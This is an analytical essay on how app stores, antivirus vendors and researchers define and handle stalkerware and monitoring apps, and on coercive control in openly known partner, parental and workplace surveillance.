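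The October text was inconsistent because it still defined stalkerware by covertness. A couples app with a permanent notification was not stalkerware under that definition, but Google banned it two sentences later. The present text removes the inconsistency by changing the definition.

| Subject | October 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of stalkerware | Collecting or sending data without adequate notice or consent, and without a persistent notification | Collecting data and sending it to a third party for monitoring |
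| Permitted roles | Parents tracking children, and enterprise management | Parents and employers, given as examples |
| Tracking a spouse | Banned, even with permission | Banned, even with permission |
| Persistent notification | Part of the definition, and also a condition for monitoring apps | Only a condition for monitoring apps |
| Disclosure in the store listing | Not among the conditions | Required |
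| Monitoring flag in the app's code | Not among the conditions | Required |

Google had adopted the new definition by June 2024. Under the old one, a vendor could argue that its app wasn't stalkerware because it showed a notice, or that the notice was adequate. Under the new one, any app that sends someone's data to another person for monitoring is stalkerware by default. It is exempt only if it is open about the monitoring and also serves a permitted role, so openness alone is not enough.

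Under the new definition, an honest family app counts as stalkerware unless an exemption applies, which stretches the word far beyond its ordinary meaning. Lack of notice or consent still matters for a separate category, spyware, which includes malicious code that sends data off a device without either.

The list of permitted roles has also become less certain. The 2020 text named only parents and enterprises, so it excluded a man who wants to track his father, who has dementia. The words "for example" in the current text might permit this, but the next sentence forbids tracking "anyone else".

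### The monitoring flag

Every Android app contains a file called a manifest, in which the developer declares basic facts about it. According to Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*, a monitoring app must carry a flag there in every version, with one of three values:

- `child_monitoring`, for apps aimed at parents who want to keep their children safe.
- `enterprise_management`, for apps aimed at companies that manage and monitor employees.
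- `other`, for everything else. Reviewers then assess whether the app qualifies for "any valid exemption categories", which the page does not list.

An app for the man whose father has dementia would have to use the third value and hope that the reviewer agreed.

During review, Google checks that the flag matches the app's store description. An app described as a parental control with monitoring functions should carry the value for child monitoring. This check compares two statements by the same developer, so it can catch carelessness or a contradictory listing, but not a developer who lies consistently. It also can't show whose phone the app will be installed on.

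The last step, in which Google Play Protect warns the device's user that a monitoring app is present, may do more for the monitored person. Because the warning comes from Google, it doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty about the app's own notification. However, a man who installs the app on his girlfriend's phone might be the only person to see the warning unless Google repeats it later, and Google's page does not mention repeating it.

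### Apple's rules

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* govern monitoring through general rules on recording, consent and device management, none of which mentions spouses.

Apple's recording rule requires apps to obtain explicit consent and give a clear visual or audible indication whenever they log or otherwise record user activity. It covers the camera, microphone, screen and other inputs. MacRumors' *Apple Forces Developers to Remove Screen Recording Code From iOS Apps* (2019) reports that Apple enforced the rule in February 2019 against apps whose analytics code recorded what customers did on screen. Developers had to disclose the recording clearly or remove the code.

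The rule suits that case well because the developer was watching its own customers, so the person giving consent was also the person being watched. A monitoring app involves two people, but the guidelines mostly refer only to "the user". For instance, Apple requires apps to notify the user and obtain consent before collecting location data, and to provide an easy way to withdraw that consent. But a man holding his sleeping girlfriend's phone can give that consent himself. Another clause comes closer to protecting her, because it forbids developers to transmit "someone's personal data" without that person's permission unless the law allows it.

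The assumption that each phone has one user can also fail in innocent ways. In a survey by Kleidermacher and colleagues, 73% of smartphone users in India shared a phone with someone in their household, compared with 8% in Japan. When a family shares a phone, one person's tap on a consent screen may expose the rest of the family to monitoring.

Apple is strictest about what apps can do. Apps may not read data outside their own storage area, which appears to rule out an app that forwards the phone's text messages, no matter who wants them. Apps that offer mobile device management, which lets an organisation control phones remotely, need Apple's permission. Apple grants it only to businesses, schools and government agencies, and in limited cases to companies that provide parental controls or device security. Before anyone buys or uses the service, the app must state on screen what data it will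 collect and how it will use that data.

Apple bars providers of device management from disclosing data to third parties for any purpose. This rule makes sense for parental controls only if a parent isn't a third party, because otherwise the app couldn't report anything to the parent. Google's definition of stalkerware, however, counts the parent as a third party. Apple seems to treat the parent as the customer the service is for, whereas Google looks at where data from the child's phone goes.

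Apple's rules also apply more widely than Google Play's. In some markets, including the European Union, developers can distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store, but Apple still checks those apps in a process called notarization. Its rules on recording, consent and device management all apply in that check. Google's conditions for store listings don't apply to an app that a vendor offers only on its own website, although Play Protect may still detect it.

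Apple has revised its guidelines twice since the spring of 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that compares versions of company policies, lists no changes to the rules on recording, consent or device management in the June revision. The October revision concerns apps that show reviewers one thing and users another. Apple already banned hidden, dormant or undocumented features. According to the Italian report *Apple cambia le regole dell’App Store* (2026), this ban is now a separate rule, and developers who try to conceal such features in an app's code will lose their account and the app's place in the store.

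The revision came after a scandal about apps that produce fake nude images. Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out* describes how such apps could reveal banned functions only after approval. A stalkerware vendor could do the same by submitting a family locator and later turning on a mode that hides it. The new rule would clearly cover that, but it is not yet known how closely Apple will search the code of approved apps.

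### One app under three descriptions

Suppose a developer has an app that sends a phone's location and text messages to a second phone. The app has its own icon and a persistent notification, and offers no way to hide either. The developer considers selling it for child safety, for staff management or to couples, changing only the flag in the code. If the app meets the stores' other requirements, the results would probably be as follows.

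| Description | Google Play | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Acceptable, with the flag for child monitoring | Location only, with notice and consent |
| Staff management | Acceptable, with the flag for enterprise management | Location only, with notice and consent |
| Couples | Refused, even if both partners agree | Location only, with notice and consent |

The developer would need Apple's permission to add device management on the iPhone, and a couples app would fit none of the purposes Apple names.

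Whether Google allows a monitoring app depends on how its maker describes it, while the description hardly affects Apple's decision. Google therefore rejects an app openly sold for watching a partner, which Apple's rules on location and consent would allow. But a controlling boyfriend who gets hold of an approved app can learn more from the Android version than from the iPhone version.

If Google rejects a couples app, the developer's obvious response is to resubmit it as a parental control. TechRadar's *Google finally bans stalkerware apps* pointed out this loophole when Google announced the policy, and some vendors had apparently made the same switch after the StealthGenie indictment. Because Google requires monitoring apps to be "exclusively" for a permitted role, the listing can no longer mention couples, but a jealous boyfriend may still find the app. Once he has installed it, the rule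 about roles no longer protects his girlfriend, and she has to rely on the persistent notification.

### Privacy International's objections

The campaign group Privacy International concludes that the notification does almost nothing to protect the person being monitored. Its response to the September 2020 announcement, *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification*, welcomes the policy as an acknowledgement of the problem but calls it insufficient. Android notifications can be suppressed, and a person who installs stalkerware almost always has physical access to the phone.

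This objection is strong because it applies to exactly the case in which the notification matters most. Google requires the app to show a notification, but an app can comply fully while the phone's settings hide it. The conclusion still goes a little too far, because the unique icon is a separate requirement, and some people who install a monitoring app won't think to suppress its notification or will do it badly.

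Privacy International also objects that exempt apps are technically no different from banned ones, and that many people monitor a partner with apps sold for parents. The later comparison by Maier and colleagues partly supports the first objection. App-store and sideloaded apps offered the same basic functions, and only some more intrusive ones were limited to sideloaded apps. The basic functions may be enough for someone who wants to know where a partner is and whom they write to.

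The group complains more broadly that exempting parents and employers makes surveillance seem normal, sometimes from a very young age, and funds an industry with close links to domestic violence. It adds that employers can be held accountable for monitoring their staff, but there is no equivalent for parents. It also doubts that Google will enforce its own rules. Google's ban on advertising spyware took effect in August 2020, but TechCrunch soon found seven companies known for stalkerware still advertising in Google's search results.

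Privacy International suggested several remedies, including that Google ban all such apps or tie the exempt ones to its own systems. Under the second option, an employer's app would run only in the part of a phone set aside for work, and a parent's app only through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Google could then check an app's role instead of relying on the developer's claim. To use a child-safety app on his girlfriend's phone, a boyfriend would first have to make her account look like a child's.

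Privacy International also proposed that Android itself show a warning that nobody can dismiss, or a regular reminder, whenever an app with intrusive capabilities is running. Google has since moved some way towards this with the monitoring flag and the Play Protect warning, neither of which was in the October 2020 text. But the flag depends on what developers declare, and Privacy International wanted the warning to depend on what the app can do, so that it would also appear for sideloaded apps whose makers declare nothing. Such a warning would reach the girlfriend in more cases, but it would also appear on the phones of millions of people who use an ordinary family locator, and some of them would learn to ignore it.

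## Capability rather than covertness: how antivirus vendors classify monitoring apps

Some antivirus companies already warn a phone's user about an app based on what it can do, whether or not it hides, which is roughly what Privacy International wanted Android to do. On this view, a visible icon does little to help a woman whose boyfriend uses the app to read her messages. An engineer can also determine what an app can do without knowing how the boyfriend set it up or what he told her. The drawback is that an app a mother openly installs on her ten-year-old's phone may get the same label, because it can do the same things.

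### Malwarebytes and Couple Tracker

Malwarebytes' *Android/Monitor* describes a category of apps that "have the ability to monitor user activity", location or browser history, or that use other surveillance techniques. The company says many of these apps do not reveal their presence to the phone's user. Hiding is therefore common in the category but not required.

Because some people use monitoring apps legitimately, Malwarebytes classifies them as potentially unwanted programs, which users may not want but which fall short of malware. It flags them even when they are on Google Play. In *Mobile stalkerware* (2019), the company concedes that such apps can help people find a lost phone or keep track of a young child, but argues that they could have the same appalling results as spyware. By its own account, its database then contained 100 stalkerware apps that no other company detected, seven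 of which were still on Google Play. A user who knowingly installed a flagged app can keep it and stop the warnings.

Malwarebytes classes an app called Couple Tracker as stalkerware without citing concealment of the app as a reason, which shows how little the category depends on secrecy. *Android/Monitor.CoupleTracker*, published under ThreatDown, the company's current name for its business products, bases the label on the app's ability to relay a person's location and phone activity in real time, along with call and text history. The app also has "delete prevention", which stops partners from hiding or removing texts and calls.

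Couple Tracker may well have been visible to both partners. Its name suggests a product for couples who know they are using it, and ThreatDown notes that people can uninstall it normally. But ThreatDown doesn't say whether the monitored partner sees an icon or a notice. The vendor clearly flagged the app without relying on covertness, but the app was only probably open about its monitoring.

Delete prevention, for example, can do harm even when the app is visible. Suppose a woman texts her sister that she wants to leave her boyfriend. On an ordinary phone she could delete the message before he looked. With Couple Tracker she couldn't, even though she could see the app's icon on her screen. If the app also showed a persistent notification, it would fall outside the Coalition's definition of stalkerware, but Malwarebytes would still warn her about it.

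### What Malwarebytes tells parents

When Malwarebytes renewed its campaign against stalkerware in 2019, readers asked how parental monitoring apps were any different. Malwarebytes put the question to several researchers in *Parental monitoring apps* (2019). Cynthia Khoo, who co-wrote a report on stalkerware for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, said there is no technological difference. Her team had struggled with apps that were advertised innocently but collected a great deal of sensitive data, so it looked at what each app could do and whether that could break Canadian law. An app that collects the private contents of someone's phone might be intercepting communications unlawfully, however its maker markets it.

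Malwarebytes nevertheless used hiding as the test when it answered its readers, concluding that any monitoring app designed to hide from the person using the device is "designed against consent". Khoo also regarded invisibility as a clear warning sign. Some parental apps fail this test. The maker of one child-safety app reviewed a stalkerware product on its website and listed being undetectable as one of the product's advantages.

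The company thus decides which apps to flag by their capability, and which apps a parent should distrust most by whether they hide themselves. That seems consistent to me, since one test doesn't have to serve both purposes.

A phone's user needs to know about every app that can be used to monitor her, while a parent choosing a monitoring app needs to know which ones are designed to hide the monitoring from the child.

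Malwarebytes' safest recommendation to parents was to avoid even the visible apps, partly because their makers had protected children's data badly. In 2018 a researcher found two unsecured TeenSafe servers holding tens of thousands of account details, including children's passwords in plain text. The same year Family Orbit left 281 gigabytes of data exposed, including photographs and videos of children. These leaks exposed children whether or not they knew about the app. This is a strong argument for paying attention to capability, because a leak exposes less when the app collects less data.

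Diana Freed, then a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, suggested that parents who still want to use such an app add one kind of monitoring at a time and have a new conversation with the child about each. A child's consent to location sharing does not cover a parent reading his messages.

### How Kaspersky, Microsoft and ESET differ

Kaspersky's *The stalkerware problem, and its solution* defines stalkerware as openly distributed commercial software that lets whoever installs it spy on the device's user. The definition doesn't mention hiding, but the typical traits listed in a Kaspersky report reposted on the forum Geeks for your information include an icon that can disappear from the menu while the app keeps running. They also include distribution through the vendor's own web pages.

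At that time Kaspersky labelled such programs "not-a-virus:Monitor". It later criticised labels like this because users may think the software is harmless. In April 2019 its Android app began to show a "Privacy Alert" when commercial spyware was monitoring the user's private information, and left the user to decide what to do (Kaspersky, 2019). The Windows version followed, and it lets the user remove the program, ignore it or add it to a list of trusted software, according to Global Security Mag's *Safe mode*.

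A label based on potential misuse can apply to a wide range of software. Kaspersky's *Stalkerware Detection* (2023) also covers legitimate programs that criminals could exploit, such as chat clients, file downloaders and password managers. A woman who saw her password manager labelled "stalkerware" could not tell from the label whether her boyfriend was watching her.

Microsoft gives more weight to whether a program is open about what it does. Its published criteria for Windows software have no separate category for stalkerware. Microsoft requires any program that stores or transmits a user's activities to give notice and get consent, and the program should not include an option to hide what it is doing. A visible family tracker could therefore pass, but it would fail if it had a stealth mode, even an unused one.

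An app's capabilities can still indirectly affect how Microsoft classifies it. Microsoft's "poor industry reputation" category covers software that trusted security providers detect, so an openly visible app could end up there because competitors flag it for what it can do. Like Apple's criteria, Microsoft's refer only to "you", the user, which is a weakness because that user might be a husband installing a tracker on his wife's laptop.

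The security company ESET comes closest to making secrecy part of the definition. It describes stalkerware as monitoring software that stalkers silently install without the victim's knowledge, according to SecurityBrief's *Android stalkerware on the rise*. But a scanner can't detect whether the victim knew about the installation, so in practice ESET must rely on features of the software, as the others do.

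In *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021), the German testing laboratory AV-TEST compared how 18 Android security apps handled 29 stalkerware apps. It pointed out that nobody has the authority to settle differences in how manufacturers classify such apps. One manufacturer may classify an app as stalkerware while another considers it less dangerous and leaves it alone. Even the products that detected an app often called it riskware, malware, a potentially unwanted application or an infection. Differences in classification may therefore explain part of the variation in detection rates.

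| Vendor | What triggers the label | Is hiding required? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | The ability to monitor activity, location or similar data | No | A detection, with the choice of removing or keeping the app |
| Kaspersky | Commercial software that lets the installer spy on the device's user | Not in the definition, though it is a typical trait | A privacy alert about the monitoring |
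| Microsoft | Storing or sending activity without notice and consent, or offering an option to hide it | No, missing consent is enough | A detection as unwanted software |
| ESET | Monitoring software that someone installed silently | Yes, in the definition | Details of the app and help with removing it, in AV-TEST's 2021 test |

### Research on dual-use apps

The case for looking beyond covert products draws heavily on a 2018 study by Chatterjee and colleagues, the first in-depth examination of the spyware that people use against their partners. They searched the web and app stores with phrases such as "catch my cheating girlfriend", used machine learning to remove irrelevant results, and identified several hundred apps that could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use apps.

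A rule aimed only at overt spyware would therefore miss most of the apps found in the study. It might not miss most of the abuse, because a few dozen spyware products could have more abusive users than hundreds of family locators. IAPP's *Kaspersky to issue stalkerware alerts to Android users* cites a 2018 study from New York University and Cornell, evidently the same one, as showing that most antivirus products did not treat stalkerware as malware because it was not illegal.

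Three years later, *Towards Stalkerware Detection with Precise Warnings* (Han, Roundy and Tamersoy, 2021) presented Dosmelt, a system for identifying what each app could do so that a scanner could show this to the user. Dosmelt used only an app's title and description, not its code. The researchers, from the French research institute INRIA and Norton's research group, reasoned that stalkerware has to advertise its functions to attract buyers, whereas ordinary spyware hides them.

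The researchers collected descriptions of 1.02 million Android apps that a large security company had seen on its customers' devices in 2019 and 2020. They listed 14 capabilities, including location tracking, keystroke logging and remote use of the camera, and labelled 4,839 apps by hand. The 1,462 apps with at least one of these capabilities counted as stalkerware. Only the entry for call recording mentioned hiding, so an app could nearly always qualify without hiding. Social media monitoring and location tracking were the most common capabilities, and 73% of the stalkerware apps had only one.

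Dosmelt gave each word in a description a weight:

weight = TF × log(N / (df + 1))

Here TF is how often the word appears in that description, N is the number of apps, and df is how many descriptions contain the word. A word like "free", which appears in almost every description, gets a weight near zero, while a rare word like "keystrokes" gets a high one. The researchers then used the votes of 500 decision trees to classify each app as stalkerware or not. After each round of training, people checked the apps the system had classified with the most confidence, and the researchers added the corrected labels to the training data.

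Dosmelt reached 96% accuracy on labelled apps that the researchers had held back for testing. It did much worse among the million unlabelled apps. People checked its most confident detections in three successive rounds and confirmed 11%, 62% and 41% of them as stalkerware. The researchers blamed the poor first round mainly on foreign-language apps that the system misread. Another probable reason is that stalkerware made up 30% of the labelled apps but is far rarer on real phones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

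Classifying apps by capability can flag apps that have legitimate uses. Dosmelt gave an app for finding a lost phone a 94.6% probability of having a stalkerware use, largely because of words such as "automatically", "quick" and "stolen". Han and colleagues count this as a success because the app does track location, but someone who installed it on her own phone would probably call it a false alarm.

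The researchers propose addressing this problem with a more precise warning. In their example, a plumber uses an app to back up his text messages because his phone often gets wet. A generic stalkerware alert would frighten him needlessly, but a notice that the app copies text messages would only confirm that it does what he wanted. A woman who had never installed the app would learn from the same notice which of her data someone else might have.

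However, Dosmelt can detect only the capabilities that the developer chose to advertise. Its accuracy also varied by capability, from 98.8% for text messages to 89% for call recording and 86% for listing installed apps. A woman who read only that an app tracked her location might wrongly conclude that it did not record her calls, and that mistake could be more dangerous than a vague warning. The researchers recommended the system only as a complement to other methods and left the wording and delivery of warnings to later work.

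They also kept covertness as a criterion. They thought prominent and repeated notifications separate apps made with good intentions from apps that profit from stalking. In June 2021 they found more than 100 automatic call recorders on Google Play, many of which forwarded recordings to an email address and were marketed as "hidden".

The researchers also submitted their verified detections to a threat list that the Coalition shares with security companies, and fewer than 3% were already on it. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues later looked for dual-use apps across 15 languages and 27 countries in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022). They classed 3,988 of 51,868 Google Play apps as dual-use, many of them parental controls, according to Maier and colleagues. By 2025 Jadhav and colleagues were searching apps' code for capabilities,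 which a developer can't disguise just by rewriting an advertisement.

### Why vendors warn instead of deleting

A capability test catches a visible app that a boyfriend forces on his girlfriend, which a test for hiding would miss. It also catches the app a mother uses to track her son and the one a delivery company uses to track its vans. These last two detections matter more if the scanner deletes every app it flags than if it only shows a warning. Deletion would stop the mother and the company from tracking, while a warning would only alert the son and the drivers to an app they already know about.

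Warnings that people learn to ignore also do harm, but little enough that an antivirus vendor can warn about a much broader category of apps than an app store can ban.

Kaspersky says it does not delete stalkerware automatically because a security product may not lawfully mark legally distributed software as malicious. That is probably not true in every country, but a company that deletes a competitor's lawful product could reasonably expect a lawsuit.

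The more important reason is that deleting the app can put the monitored person in danger, because the person who installed it may notice at once when it stops sending data. Kaspersky warns that the consequences range from a minor escalation of a conflict to physical violence, and that organisations helping victims of domestic abuse have seen such cases. The installer is also likely to be close by, since stalkers usually come from the victim's family, social circle or workplace, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's news site.

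Kleidermacher and colleagues found that some targets who know about the stalkerware leave it installed because they fear retaliation. A scanner that deletes the app overrides a decision they made for their own safety. Google Play Protect warns the user and turns the app off, which may alert whoever is monitoring them even though the app stays on the phone.

### Handling a detection safely

Because of this danger, the Coalition wants security companies to let users decide whether to remove stalkerware, but not every product has done so. In AV-TEST's 2021 test, Kaspersky's app explained what the attacker was doing but immediately recommended removal, and the Chinese company Antiy's app uninstalled the stalkerware while giving little information.

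Han and colleagues also point out that a man who sees a warning while installing stalkerware may uninstall the scanner. They would prefer to warn everyone who uses the phone except him, which is hard because a scanner can't tell who is holding the phone.

The email alerts that the Coalition Against Stalkerware suggests for such cases are not always safe either. Some apps in Malwarebytes' category can read every email account on the phone, so the boyfriend might see the alert before his girlfriend does. What the app can read determines whether she can safely receive a warning or look for help on that phone. A precise list of the app's capabilities would help her, provided it is complete.

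The option to ignore a detection creates a similar problem. It spares the mother repeated warnings about an app she chose, but a man with access to his girlfriend's phone could use it to stop the scanner from warning her. The Coalition's advice against safe lists covers only apps that the scanner catches during installation. AV-TEST suggests that people who check their own phones also look at which apps the scanner is set to ignore.

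Someone who finds stalkerware may want to plan before removing it. The National Cyber Security Alliance, an American non-profit, recommends working with a domestic-violence advocate on a safety plan, and contacting the police if that feels safe. Removal can also destroy evidence. AV-TEST advises anyone who wants to press charges to keep the phone with the stalkerware still on it, and notes that in extreme cases experts recommend switching to a different phone with a new number.

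## Control rather than secrecy: when the monitored person knows

A woman who finds a tracking app on her phone, and leaves it there because she fears her boyfriend's reaction, is no longer under covert surveillance. But he can still see where she goes, and he may have more power over her than before, because she now plans her day around what he will see.

Domestic-violence advocates and many researchers regard coercive control as the main wrong in partner surveillance, whether or not the surveillance is secret. *Track, harass, repeat* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, defines coercive control as a pattern of abusive behaviour that controls someone through manipulation, pressure and fear. A single demand to look at a phone would not normally qualify, but daily demands backed by threats would.

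### How open monitoring controls a person

Suppose the boyfriend tells his girlfriend to share her location with him all day. She knows he will ask about any stop he doesn't recognise, so she gives up visiting a friend he dislikes without his having to forbid it. He may not even look at the map that week, but she can't tell when he is looking and has to behave as though he always is. If he had monitored her secretly, he would have learned about the visits, but the monitoring would have given her no reason to stop making them.

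The arrangement lasts because ending it can be dangerous, just as deleting stalkerware can be. In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) describe the "blank slate" problem. If someone removes a partner's access without a plausible excuse, the partner may conclude that she distrusts him or has something to hide, and if the relationship is already abusive, the abuse may get worse. They criticise Apple for notifying the other person, in the couple's message thread, when an iPhone user stopped sharing her location. This openness helps an abusive partner, because he learns at once that she has tried to get away from him.

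A woman who stops sharing her location may still be monitored. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) warns in its guide *Location tracking* that the other person may track her some other way or force her to share her location again. A woman who keeps sharing her location may therefore appear to consent when she is managing a danger.

Her agreement means little if she could not safely have said no. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Information for media* acknowledges that for many survivors "it is not safe to refuse" to share a device's code. The threat need not involve violence or even be spoken. Levy and Schneier point out that a partner may know about her immigration status or health, hold intimate photographs of her, or control her money. He can make his silence or support depend on her accepting the monitoring.

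### What survivors described

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reported on focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who worked with survivors. Twenty of the 89 participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's phone. Twenty-seven described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family phone plan.

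Ownership gave abusers power that did not depend on secrecy. One woman's husband had put her phone in his name, and the phone company would not let her change it. Another participant said that any argument led to a demand for the phone back. At least eight victims reported that an abuser had destroyed their devices, and some abusers took phones so that victims could not call the police.

Freed and colleagues call this kind of abuser a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who is properly logged in and uses the same screens and menus as anyone else. An antivirus scanner has nothing to find, because the abuser has the password or owns the account.

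The interviews also show that a person can know about someone's access without knowing how far it goes. Some survivors knew that their partner paid for the phone plan, but hadn't realised how much of their activity he could see through it. A test that sorts all monitoring into hidden and disclosed is hard to apply to these cases, because the partner hadn't concealed the account but the survivors didn't understand what it let him see. A notice saying only that monitoring was on would have left them nearly as uninformed.

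All the survivors were women who had come to the city's support centres, and most had already left the relationship. The study is good evidence of how abusers use technology, but it can't show how common each practice is.

### What people ask for on infidelity forums

In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied people who wanted to monitor their partners. They define partner surveillance as deliberate surveillance of a partner "with or without their knowledge", so the definition does not require secrecy. They collected almost 19,000 threads from five public forums, then set aside two that consisted almost entirely of advertisements for particular spyware products. From each of the other three, where people discuss infidelity, they randomly sampled 250 threads and looked for any plan to use technology to invade a partner's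 privacy.

They found such plans in 370 of the 750 threads, or roughly half. The share was 78% on a forum devoted to "investigative equipment" and 18% on a general support forum. The support forum had about 40 times as many threads as the equipment forum, so the overall figure overstates how much of the discussion was about surveillance.

In about a third of the relevant threads, a user made a fairly harmless request, often for emotional support, and others escalated by encouraging monitoring or suggesting something more severe. The proportion was similar on all three forums. In a handful of threads, users talked someone out of monitoring, for example by asking when the checking would ever stop.

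Much of the advice did not require stalkerware. Users explained what one partner could learn about the other from the phone plans, cloud accounts and tablets that couples often share. App store reviews and stalkerware scanners don't catch this kind of monitoring because it relies on ordinary household devices and accounts.

Most of this surveillance was still meant to be secret, and some users advised others to act normally while watching. The study therefore somewhat supports the claim that covertness is evidence of wrongdoing. But it undermines the idea that one can find covert surveillance by looking for hidden apps.

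Other advice involved no secrecy. Users urged one another to demand complete access to a partner's devices and accounts, and to treat refusal as a sign of cheating. A partner who faces that demand must either give up her privacy or appear to confess. In many of these threads, users described partners, once suspected of cheating, who were still giving full access months or years later. One user remarked on how much people confess when they believe a partner has a detailed record of what they did, even if no record exists. Secrecy would have defeated his purpose, because his power over her depended on her believing that he was watching.

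Tseng and colleagues looked only at public, English-language forums and did not count how often users recommended each method, so their work can't show whether open demands are more common than secret monitoring.

### Location sharing between partners

Most couples who share their locations are probably not in abusive relationships. The University of Illinois' *How location sharing apps change the ways we communicate* describes an online survey in which people in the United States and Britain said they shared their location with a partner mostly for practical reasons, such as timing dinner or deciding who would collect the children. Only a few mentioned pressure or expectations from a partner or relative. That number may be too low. PsyPost's *Why people share their smartphone location data with friends and family* notes that the researchers did not ask directly about partner violence and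 that their sample was largely white, heterosexual and highly educated.

The eSafety Commissioner's survey of 2,046 Australian adults asked about expectations instead. Of these adults, 13.6% thought it reasonable for a partner to expect to track them whenever the partner wanted, and 23.3% thought it reasonable for a partner to expect their passwords or device codes. Acceptance of tracking was about as common among people aged 35 to 44 (18.9%) as among those aged 18 to 24 (18.6%), although press coverage emphasised the younger group. The survey measured attitudes, so some people who accept these expectations may never have faced them.

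In a statement reported by Cyber Daily, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, acknowledged that couples may have practical and safe reasons to consent to tracking, but she was concerned that people had come to see the expectation of it as normal. That expectation can make consent hard to withdraw. A woman who offers to share her location on a long drive has made a choice, but if her boyfriend thinks every girlfriend owes him this, she will have to justify ever switching it off.

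Young people in Australia described this problem to Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto (2025), whose research included a survey of more than 1,000 people and focus groups with 28 people aged 16 to 25. Everyone in the focus groups had shared their location with a partner or knew someone who had. They could recognise obsessive tracking as a warning sign, but found it hard to opt out because partners and friends would take it as distrust. Many had first been tracked by their parents.

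Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto also discuss the murder of Lilie James, a 21-year-old whose former boyfriend, Paul Thijssen, killed her in Sydney in October 2023. The inquest heard that he had tracked her location on Snapchat and had asked a mutual friend to keep an eye on her at a party. A friend of both saw the tracking as a sign of love and care. So at least one other person knew about the tracking, but this did not protect her. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports a related concern that when victims describe such tracking, other people may reply that they and their partners do it too.

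Some evidence points the other way. *Privacy paradox among romantic couples* (2025) reports a survey of 434 people in Taiwan who used location-sharing apps with a partner. People who were more comfortable with monitoring felt less intruded upon. The standardised coefficient was −0.42, so one standard deviation more comfort went with 0.42 of a standard deviation less perceived intrusion, controlling for the other factor in the model. People who guarded their relationship more closely against rivals were also somewhat more satisfied with it (coefficient 0.20).

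This finding does not show that open monitoring is good for couples, because the survey measured only the satisfaction of the people doing the guarding. A jealous man may well be happier when he can see where his girlfriend is, but the survey did not include her view. The finding is weaker still because the author originally predicted the opposite and changed the hypothesis after seeing the data. The survey also covered only people in stable relationships, and the author suggests that some who go along with monitoring to preserve harmony may privately resent it.

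Many couples may never have discussed phone privacy. *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (2026), a study of how couples set boundaries around their phones without discussing them, notes that earlier research offers little evidence on whether partners are willing to talk about privacy. If they never have, neither can say what the other agreed to. A husband who has known his wife's code for years might sincerely believe he is allowed to read her messages, while she thinks he has it for emergencies.

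### Employees who have to agree

Dependence can also make consent unreliable at work. Suppose a company tells its delivery drivers that an app will record their location during every shift, and asks them to sign a consent form. The company hides nothing, but a driver who needs the job will sign the form whether or not she objects to the app.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, doubts that such a signature counts as consent. According to its 2020 guidelines on consent, an employee asked to agree to something like camera monitoring is unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing or suffering repercussions. The Board concludes that employers can't rely on consent for most of the personal data they handle, but allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences for the employee. If a film crew comes to record part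 of an office, for instance, employees can freely consent to appear as long as those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building.

The delivery company may still be able to track its vans on another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests. It would have to show that the tracking is necessary and that the drivers' own interests do not outweigh it. It would normally have to tell the drivers as well, although covert investigations of suspected misconduct raise separate questions. Tracking a van during deliveries is fairly easy to defend on this basis, but tracking a driver's own phone on a Sunday is not, even if she has agreed to it in writing.

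Telling workers about monitoring seems to help only partly. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with higher stress regardless of how employers designed it, but workers had better attitudes where it was more transparent and less invasive. A hidden system might cause less stress while it stayed undiscovered, which is a reason not to judge monitoring by stress alone.

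Paid care combines the problems of monitoring at work and in the family. Levy and Schneier describe families who put cameras in a relative's nursing-home room, often because they fear that staff will mistreat her. The camera records the carer, who can hardly refuse, and also records the resident while she bathes, dresses and talks to visitors. If she has dementia, a relative usually has the authority to consent for her, and it is often the same relative who wants the camera. Seven American states had passed rules on such cameras when Levy and Schneier wrote, but most of them treated the family's wishes as the resident's own.

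A regulator can require the driver's company to justify what it collects, which gives her one advantage over the girlfriend. Judges and legislators are generally reluctant to intervene in family life, as Levy and Schneier point out, so a man who tracks his girlfriend openly may never have to justify it to anyone.

### Refusal, stopping and limits on scope

If monitoring is wrong because it controls someone, her knowing about it can't settle whether it is acceptable. One alternative test is whether she could have refused without suffering for it. If a girlfriend must share her location or move out, the monitoring fails this test, as it should, but passes a test of covertness because she knows about it. It is hard to see what could justify monitoring between adult partners that fails the refusal test.

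The test of free refusal works less well for children. A mother may insist on knowing where her ten-year-old is even if he objects, because she is responsible for his safety. Levy and Schneier accept that a duty of care can sometimes justify access the other person has not authorised. The test therefore needs exceptions for people with legitimate authority, and someone has to decide who those people are. Google avoids that decision for couples by banning apps for tracking a spouse, even with permission.

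Another test is whether the monitored person can stop the monitoring later. An off switch is not enough if using it notifies the boyfriend. Levy and Schneier therefore favour settings that people can change discreetly, along with occasional prompts to confirm whether they still want to share, since relationships change. But the same settings would let a ten-year-old stop sharing his location without his mother noticing, or a driver without the company noticing. They also protect the girlfriend only to a limited extent, because her boyfriend may demand an explanation when her location stops updating.

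Limiting what an app reveals and how long it runs helps even when the monitored person cannot refuse. Levy and Schneier give the example of License+, an app for monitoring teenage drivers that showed parents only which city the teenager was in and stopped working after 100 hours of use, which was long enough to coach a new driver. The Taiwanese survey offers some support for such limits, since people who reported more extensive use of location-sharing apps felt more intruded upon. But a parent whose child is missing needs a street address, so no single limit will suit every purpose.

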